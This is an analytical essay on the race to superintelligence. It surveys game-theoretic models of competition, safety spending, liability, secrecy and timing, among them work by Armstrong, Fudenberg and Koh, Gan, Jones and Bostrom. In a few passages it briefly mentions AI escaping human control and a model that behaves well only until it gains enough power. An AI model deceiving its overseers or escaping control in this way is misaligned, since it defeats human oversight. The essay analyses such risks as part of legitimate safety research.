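Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the prize for winning a race to superintelligence, and they also argue that winning would be more dangerous than the race's supporters admit. Even a winner with aligned AI could face a rival's preventive war, misuse of the AI by whoever controlled it, a series of disruptions that ended in collapse, or a gradual transfer of power to machines. Laws and treaties would help with some of these dangers, but they take time to negotiate, and a race leaves less time. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation before the next arrives.

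The paper puts the argument into numbers, meant only to show how a country would rank the outcomes:

| A country's payoff | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After also doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the bottom row, but this is true only of strict dominance. A country that races never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races, so a cautious government would still race.

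The argument works if racing alone is even slightly worse than mutual restraint, because the game is then a stag hunt. The paper lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a lone racer might lose control of its AI and so never gain the advantage. It treats this only as a modest reduction in the benefits of racing, and a government that also counted the harm a catastrophe would do to it would put the payoff below 3. A government that thought the chance of losing control was tiny would not be persuaded.

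The two philosophers leave open whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think no country is in that position, because a country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race.

### Racing for a prize that may not exist

Governments act on what they believe, so a false belief that the winner takes all can drive a race just as well as a true one. In the United States, companies that wanted money or lighter regulation helped spread this belief. Transformer repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In its proposals for the 2025 American AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every request, including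 looser copyright rules.

Some people who warn about China are sincere, as Transformer accepts, but sincere people can also profit. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay on the race, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer has ties to this debate too. It discloses that its main funder also financed RAND and another think tank that, by Transformer's account, shaped the Biden administration's policy on China.

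That administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in 2022, partly because some officials believed that whoever built artificial general intelligence first would gain lasting dominance. Several of President Trump's advisers have since rejected the idea that such AI is close, yet his government still talks about winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning meant that the world runs on American technology rather than China's. Winning in that sense would be valuable, but it would give the United States a large market share rather than a decisive strategic advantage.

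In a 2025 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found no sign in public statements or known investments that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence, and Rendall and colleagues later found none either. He and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt such AI is imminent. A secret project would not appear in public plans, but it would need enormous computing power, and Transformer reports no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a path to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

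Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because acting on the story could make it true. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that fear of a rival's permanent advantage has already started a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had argued otherwise earlier that year, pointing out that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and that researchers still moved freely between countries.

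There is little direct evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese policy. The clearest example in Transformer's account comes from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, just as Washington released its AI plan. The plan's opening line said that the United States was racing for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

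## Why competition lowers spending on safety

The pessimistic argument also assumes that developers face a safety tax. The term comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, 2023).

Safety work takes computing power that companies could use for other things. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its chips between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. In the main scenario, which is illustrative, not measured, 50% of the chips go to improving models, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Others have proposed much larger shares for safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research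 budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Safety testing also takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. A monopolist would have to pay for testing too, but its customers would still be there afterwards. Competition makes delay more damaging, because a company can fall behind its rivals as well as lose a few months of revenue.

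### Two teams and the gap between them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that disaster is avoided, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

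A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the laggard can win only by going just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard will therefore undercut the leader if

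s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula.

Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.2. It would do so, because it gets nothing if the leader wins and has almost a 20% chance of success if it wins itself. The leader is secure only at 0.3, where the laggard has no precautions left to cut, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the laggard's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it undercuts the leader or lets it win. The chance of disaster falls to 40%.

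When enmity is below 1, the game also has equilibria that the formula doesn't cover, in which the leader is less safe than this. They depend on the laggard being willing to win at a safety level so low that it would rather lose.

The laggard never wins in this model. The leader cuts its precautions only because the laggard could cut its own, and a smaller gap forces the leader to cut more. Two equal teams would take no precautions and be certain to cause a disaster, even if they disliked each other only slightly. This implausible result follows from the assumption that the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory.

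Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But racing may increase enmity. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

### More teams, and what they know

With more than two teams, the capability gap between the top two determines the winner's safety level. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than skimping on safety. The average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1), so adding teams tends to narrow it. If µ and enmity are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

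More teams also add danger when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that takes slightly fewer precautions gains the same extra chance of winning however many rivals it has. But its lower safety only matters if it wins, and its chance of winning falls from one in two with two teams to one in five with five. Taking fewer precautions therefore looks less risky to each team when it has more rivals.

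However, adding teams makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

The model's most surprising result is about information. The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas:

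| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is never worse than knowledge in this model, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to spend less on safety. Whether it is better for teams to know about each other or only about themselves depends on how hostile they are and how much skill matters. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that hostile teams might do better to keep their progress secret, but accept that secrecy could make it harder to build trust.

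This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), replaces that rule with a contest between two players in which the better performer is more likely, but not certain, to win. In their model, a race is decisive if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Armstrong's model is the extreme case of an infinitely decisive race.

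Information then has two opposite effects. Players who learn that they are far apart compete less, since cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins, while those who learn that they are close cut corners to get ahead. In a very decisive race the second effect is stronger, so Armstrong's result holds. As luck becomes more important, the first effect outweighs the second, and it is often safer for both sides to know where they stand. Jensen and colleagues conclude that publicity reduces risk unless the rivals are very hostile and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

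At present, the leading developers mostly see from public rankings that they are close to each other. If a small lead decides this race, better measurement of capabilities could therefore make it more dangerous. But these models include only the effect on the racers. Governments and the public also need to know what AI can do, and an agreement to slow down would be hard to verify without that knowledge.

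Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The danger is greater if the loser's precautions matter too, partly because losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions. Each team also has less reason to spend on safety when the outcome depends on the other's efforts as well as its own.

### When the finish looks near

In Armstrong's model, everyone calculates the best choice and makes it once. In other models, rivals react to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models such a contest between two firms. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whatever has worked well for others.

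In one model of an AI race, players need a certain number of steps to reach supremacy in some area of AI. Each step brings a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe players pay for precautions and move at normal speed. Unsafe players move v times as fast but have a probability p of a disaster that wipes out their gains. A third group starts out safe and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round.

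When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the small benefits along the way. Two safe players share the prize equally. Two unsafe players do too, but they finish v times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so they earn v(1 − p) times as much per round. Both players are therefore better off safe if p is above 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe players are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between the two thresholds, most players end up unsafe even though all of them would do better if everyone were safe. In one simulation with a 75% risk of disaster, 81% of players ended up ignoring safety.

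The result doesn't depend entirely on imitation. With the same 50% gain in speed, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is between 33% and 67%, so players who calculated carefully would also choose to be unsafe. Above 67%, the game is a stag hunt, and such players could both stay safe if each trusted the other to do so.

When the finish is far away, the benefits of each step matter more than the final prize, and players who copy their opponents can keep most of the population safe. In two simulations of long races, again with a 75% risk, unsafe players made up only 13% and 20% of the population. Copying works best when unsafe development is hard to detect, but players do better by always being safe when detection is easy.

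Han and colleagues conclude that announcing human-level AI as imminent could make developers less careful. They also warn against overregulation, because both players gain by going fast when the risk is below the lower threshold. That warning is weaker for superintelligence, because in their model a disaster hurts only the player who caused it, so the threshold leaves out harm to everyone else.

### Cheaper chips and fewer companies

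Governments can influence the race through the price of computing power. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. The parameter θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as its performance rises, so a high θ means a large safety tax.

Cheaper chips could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on θ. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If cheaper chips let it double the computing power for both, that chance rises to 83% when θ is 0.5 but falls to 74% when θ is 2. In this example, cheaper chips raise the chance of avoiding disaster if θ is below 1 and lower it if θ is above 1. Nobody knows what θ would be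 for superintelligence.

A very large government subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can be careful without losing the race. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely. The benefit of a very large subsidy depends on the company caring about performance only as a way to win. If it also profits from having powerful AI sooner, it may keep hurrying.

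Helping the more careful company doesn't always reduce the risk of disaster. If the two companies disagree greatly about how hard safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the one that thinks safety is hard. If they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to help the less worried company. That company would cut many corners if it were behind but might cut fewer if it were ahead, while the worried one would be fairly careful either way. Jensen and his co-authors checked these results by calculating equilibria for many different values, so they are patterns in the model and not proofs.

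Governments can also influence how many companies compete. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when more companies share a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. As a result, artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

When more than a certain number of firms compete, they all keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. Dziuda says they do so "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A firm that leaves the race still suffers if a competitor causes a catastrophe, so it might as well try to win. This could explain why executives warn about AI while building it, and why some ask for rules that would bind their competitors too.

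If there are fewer firms than this same critical number, giving every firm more computing power may make the race safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above that number, extra resources make catastrophe more likely. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors therefore see a case for limiting the number of firms and then supporting those that remain. They also think a cautious public project could help, as could a firm that credibly committed to going slowly, because its rivals would then slow down too.

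Both this model and Jensen's can imply that a race with fewer serious competitors is better. Neither includes the risk that the winner will misuse its power, a risk that is probably greater when only a few companies have the technology.

### When safety pays

Armstrong's model subtracts safety from a team's score, but customers might prefer the safer product. Jensen et al. give the example of driverless cars, which few people would buy if they were capable but unsafe. In their model, this demand for safety makes θ low or even negative, so the safety tax shrinks or disappears.

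Anthropic's stock-market filing partly supports this objection. The company told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the company also warned it might have to withdraw or retrain a model, at great expense, if it discovered a flaw only after release. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so the filing doesn't show how much these concerns affect what Anthropic spends.

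Customers also reward only the safety they can see. They notice if a model deletes their files, but they can't tell whether it would try to escape human control in a situation nobody has tested. A model that behaved well only until it had enough power would sell as well as an aligned one. And AI companies partly share a reputation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that an accident with any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry. A company that prevents an accident therefore protects its competitors too, without being paid for it.

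Even a company known for caution may think speed matters more than caution. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself.

Liability would change a different assumption, that a disaster is equally bad for whoever causes it and for everyone else. Suppose a team that causes a disaster has to pay a penalty L, measured in the same units as the prize. The laggard then has more to lose by winning recklessly, and the leader in the two-team model can afford a safety level of

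(Δ + L + LΔ)/(e + L), up to 1.

With a gap of 0.3, an enmity of 1 and a penalty worth half the prize, this is about 0.63, so the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 37%. With the penalty, even two equal teams would take some precautions.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic accepts that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. But even if the prize were only the $1.2 trillion at which Parekh values each of the two leading start-ups, a penalty worth half of it would be $600 billion, which a struggling laggard couldn't pay. Nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says companies also have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace.

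Companies would therefore have to pay for the worst risks in advance, perhaps through insurance. One expert who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, proposed that developers set up a jointly owned insurer, which they could use to police one another and set minimum standards. This might work even if courts were slow, because each developer would have a reason to inspect the others, whose accidents it would help pay for.

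Some safety research also improves the product, such as work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably. Unlike Armstrong's teams, a company doing this work doesn't have to choose between capability and safety, and competition might even encourage it. Competition still discourages precautions that bring no commercial benefit, such as testing a finished model for another three months. Research that serves both purposes can also speed up the race, and a company could use it to meet a required level of safety spending without doing anything it hadn't already planned. Gan notes that it is hard to tell safety research from capability research. Under the rules Gan tested, committing a fixed share to safety before knowing how well the research will work has little downside, unless that research also advances capability.

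Competition doesn't always make companies release products earlier. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) drops the assumption that going first is always an advantage. In its model, firms may rush to release AI, but they may also wait too long because each hopes to learn from its rivals' mistakes. Such waiting seems more likely with ordinary products than with superintelligence, since a company can't learn much from a rival's mistake that destroys them both.

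Finally, a company could do more safety work without slowing its research if it took the computing power from its customers. Gan considers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received, and the company uses the freed computing power for safety early enough, the chance falls to 51% without delaying capabilities. Both figures depend on the scenario's assumptions. The calculation also covers a single regulated developer, whereas in a race customers could move to a rival that served them better.

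## How fast rivals develop compared with a single decision-maker

Competition makes developers hurry, but a developer with no rivals might hurry too. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, more people would die with every year of delay. To work out how much competition speeds up development, we first need to know how fast a single decision-maker would go after weighing the benefits of AI against the danger.

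### One decision-maker's choice

Economists often put a value on a year of life, which lets them compare a risk of death with a rise in income. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) begins with the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, and values a year of that person's life at about $250,000, or six times as much. He then imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody.

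Running this AI for another year puts 1% of all future life at risk. Each year of life is worth six times what people consume in it, so the expected loss equals 6% of future consumption. The gain is 10%, so the decision-maker should go ahead. If the annual risk is 2%, the loss is 12%, and the decision-maker should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures, so the example shows only how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

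Even a decision-maker who goes ahead should stop eventually, because as people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In the 1% case, the time to stop is when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Much of the economic literature assumes that extra money loses its value faster than this. On one common version of that assumption, the AI runs for only four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the chance of extinction is 4%.

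That version also limits how well off money can make anyone. Jones calculates that people should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for AI that raises annual growth from 2% to 10%, and at most 7.1% for AI that makes them infinitely rich. The limit doesn't apply to the benefit of longer lives. If the AI that raised growth to 10% also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

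The answer also depends on how much weight the decision-maker gives to the distant future. These are the highest acceptable risks for an AI that brings infinite wealth:

| | AI only makes people rich | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's usual weight on the future | 7% | 30% |
| Much more weight on the future | 3% | 91% |

Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI only makes people rich, because extinction would destroy all of that future. But if AI also lengthens lives, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk, because every later generation would live longer too.

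The 91% is less alarming than it looks, because Jones's decision-maker has to use AI now or never. If people could have the same cures thirty years later at a lower risk, anyone who cared about the distant future would usually wait. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk further. He also cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if some of its potential harm is irreversible. The online essay *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option of a pause to Jones's model. Its author discovered an error in the calculations in 2025 and then found that pausing was best in some cases.

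Delay looks much worse to someone who counts only the people alive today. Bostrom (2026) takes this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Suppose a person has 40 years left, but would live another 1,000 if superintelligence went well. Even with a 90% chance of death, the gamble would give 100 years on average. In Bostrom's fuller models, which include progress in safety and the declining value of extra years, accepting a high risk of catastrophe is still often the better choice. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

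Whether to build superintelligence is a separate question from when to build it. Suppose building it now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and 1% of people die each year. A decision-maker who cares only about the living should wait another year if safety research would bring the risk below about 19.2%, because the better odds would outweigh the deaths in the meantime. A decision-maker who also cares about future generations, and expects humanity to last a million years, loses only a millionth of the future by waiting a year, so a reduction in risk ten thousand times smaller would be enough to justify the delay.

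When Bostrom introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he wrote that he had set aside how to minimise the risk of extinction, and that an overall judgment would have to include other factors. One critic in the discussion still expected people to cite the paper as a general argument for acceleration. According to another comment, governments usually take an even narrower view than Bostrom's, since they give little weight to people in other countries, let alone people in future millennia.

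Damon Binder reached a similar result in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who valued their own survival should gamble even more. He concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because a developer willing to accept a 10% risk might use better techniques to go ahead sooner at that same risk.

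### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters happen, so a hazard of 2% a year means roughly a 2% chance each year.

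A firm at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of a per year and lowers its rival's at a rate of b, which is smaller than a. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at a − b. If both go at speed g, exactly keeping pace with the threshold, profits grow at g(a − b) and there is no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(a − b) to the growth of profits. In return, each firm runs a constant risk of losing everything. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, both firms do better by pacing when

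hazard > (1 − g)(a − b).

For example, suppose the threshold rises half as fast as the firms can go, and a − b is 4% a year. Both firms then do better by pacing if the hazard is above 2% a year.

A firm loses more growth by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. Suppose a is 10% and b is 6%. If both firms drop to half speed, each loses 5 percentage points of growth from its own progress but regains 3 because its rival does less damage. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full 5 points, so it will slow down alone only if the hazard is above (1 − g)a, which is 5% a year here.

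These two cutoffs give three regions:

| Hazard | In this example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(a − b) | below 2% a year | only racing |
| between the cutoffs | 2% to 5% a year | racing and pacing |
| above (1 − g)a | above 5% a year | only pacing |

Below the lower cutoff, neither firm wants an agreement to slow down, because it would leave both worse off when they count only their own profits. But at a hazard of 1.5% a year, thirty years of racing would carry a 36% chance of disaster, and everyone else would bear that risk too. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they gave some weight to the harm to society.

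Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. In one of the paper's examples, the follower always races. A leader that slows down until the follower catches up, and then races again, ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. As in the RAND model, the threat of racing permanently can keep both sides pacing. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

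In this version of the model, pacing is an equilibrium whenever both firms would be better off pacing, because each firm sees the other's progress immediately and can respond before it has fallen behind. The firms therefore do not face a prisoner's dilemma.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall by half, to 1% and 2.5% a year, because the firms then give up less growth to keep pace with safety. In another version of the analysis, the hazard rises as AI gets further ahead of safety, and the same cutoffs apply to a single figure that summarises the hazard over the whole race. Some danger of a race then remains whenever safety research is slower than AI development.

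Starting late is a bigger problem, because a pause doesn't remove the danger from existing AI, which stays above the threshold until safety catches up. Firms far above it would have to give up growth and still face the hazard for years. With the 3% hazard and 10% discount rate above, two level firms would stop and wait only if safety could catch up within about 2.6 years.

In the model, the firms' actions do not affect how fast safety grows. Fudenberg and Koh also cite a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe about a race to use a risky technology, in which a competitor that waits can learn more before going ahead.

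### Why hidden progress matters

AI companies often have better models than the ones they have released. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys the new model. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out. The rival will race in response, but it can't undo the lead, so its threat to respond is weaker.

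The longest delay that still allows pacing depends on how dangerous racing is. With the same numbers as before, the paper's formula gives about 4.8 years at a hazard of 3% a year, but only five months at 2.1%, just above the lower cutoff. These examples use growth rates that are low for an AI company. If profits, the hazard and the discount rate all changed ten times as fast, the limits would fall to about six months and two weeks, respectively. Beyond the limit, only racing is stable, so secrecy turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing remains stable however long the delay.

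The firms can therefore gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on their unreleased AI systems. This argument for such reports seems sound, and it may be even stronger than the theoretical model implies. The theoretical model assumes that an undeployed system earns nothing and endangers nobody. But AI companies already use unreleased systems for their own research, which could speed up the race, and a system might escape control before any customer has used it.

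### Three labs and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify how the speed of development differs between rivals and a single decision-maker. He reuses the illustrative scenario from his work on safety spending. The scenario ends when AI surpasses the best experts. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to use for improving its models, while its safety spending stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If they survive, they compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

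In this model, slowing down reduces risk by giving safety knowledge time to build up before AI reaches each new level, but it also adds risk by increasing the months spent with AI that is already dangerous. Under Gan's main assumptions, the reduction is much larger.

Racing labs differ from a single decision-maker in two ways. They compete for the prize, and each ignores the harm that its own speed could do to the other two. Gan removes these differences separately, and then together:

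| | Computing power for capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Labs still compete, but each counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Labs don't compete, but each ignores the risk to the others | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule that maximises the labs' total payoff | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(The 37 months comes from the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

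A racing lab goes so fast because it gains by beating its rivals and ignores most of the danger it creates. Arriving a month sooner raises its expected payoff by 0.25% because it gets its money earlier, and by another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize. The added danger threatens all three labs equally, but each counts only its own third of the loss. A lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if that raises the chance of survival by at least three times what the lab would gain from arriving a month sooner, or about 8.3% of the current level (for example, from 25% to 27%). Under the common rule, one of the labs gets the prize whatever happens, so nobody gains by winning it from someone else. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by at least 0.25% of its current level.

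Gan emphasises the contest because removing it first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But that share depends on the order of the changes. If each lab first had to count all the danger it adds, the risk would already fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, so the labs' disregard for each other's losses matters more than the prize. The paper therefore doesn't show that competition for profit is always the main problem.

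The common rule's 69 months is also hard to take literally. The labs would put almost nothing into capability research for nearly six years while their computing power doubled every six months, growing about 2,900-fold, and it isn't obvious who would pay for that. If the rule could delay AI by at most a year, the best choice would be to use 7.7% of computing power for capabilities. The period would then last 30 months, with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

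Even so, the unusual patience of Gan's decision-maker explains only part of the gap. Someone who cared only about people alive today would lose about 0.08% of them with each month of delay, at Jones's death rate of 1% a year. In Gan's scenario, slowing a full-speed race by a month raises the chance of survival by about a hundred times that amount. So Bostrom could be right that existing people should accept a large risk, and the labs could still be going much too fast for them.

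### Publishing research, slowing down alone, and safety audits

Like a common rule, having every lab publish its capability research immediately would remove both incentives. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so its share of the benefit from speed would match its share of the danger. In Gan's model, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

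This result is less practical than it sounds. A lab that published late or kept some of its research private would get a head start, and foreign rivals could read the published work. Gan also assumes that three labs sharing their research advance at the speed of their average effort, so pooling their ideas makes none of them faster. In practice, shared discoveries might speed everyone up.

One cautious lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps even if it loses. If the prize is relatively small, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed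 up. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't hold, because each could gain by breaking it.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the model. It could still reduce risk if it led to more safety work. If it made every lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would take the extra computing power from their customers, and would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with about 4% if the same increase in safety work came with a common rule on speed.

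More productive safety research has a similar effect. If the labs learned 25% more from each month of it and kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%. This resembles Binder's worry about spreading safety techniques, although here most of the benefit remains.

### Where these numbers come from

These figures aren't forecasts, because Gan assumed the main inputs. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, and set how strongly the prize rewards speed to produce that split. The model therefore produced the 69 months but not the 18. The reward for speed he needed isn't extreme, since it gives a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals a 55% chance of winning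 the prize.

If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no reward for speed makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on capabilities. The same risk is then spread over less time, so each month with dangerous AI carries more risk and getting through the period quickly becomes more attractive. With a nine-month period, a lab whose rivals spent 50% would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race as fast as it could. If Gan leaves the reward for speed at its original level, the labs race at the maximum of 95%. A short period is therefore inconsistent with the assumed spending of 50%, but it makes the race worse.

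The calibration also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. Labs would then spend more than half their computing power on capabilities even if speed didn't affect who won the prize. The typical AI researcher in surveys puts the risk from AI below that threshold, at 5% to 10%. Gan replies that the survey figures should be lower than his, since they aren't specifically about development at full speed. That's fair, but nobody has measured how big the difference is.

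The same failure can occur if either of two other assumptions is far enough off. The first is that a year's pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. If the risk after the pause were above about 49%, no reward for speed would fit. The second is that half the danger comes from having powerful AI around and half from training more powerful AI. If having powerful AI around made up more than about 79% of the danger, slowing down would add too much exposure to it.

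### When a rival seems certain to go ahead

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a large enough hazard stops the race, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the threat of an enormous catastrophe may not stop it. In his model, two players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, and the first to deploy wins nearly everything. If the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it.

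Suppose a safe AI is worth 20 to the player that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying it reduces that player's payoff by 4. The AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe reduces each player's payoff by 100. A player that deploys first has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 4 = −8. If its rival deploys first, its expected payoff is −20, because it faces the same chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. It would therefore rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even though deploying first has a negative expected payoff.

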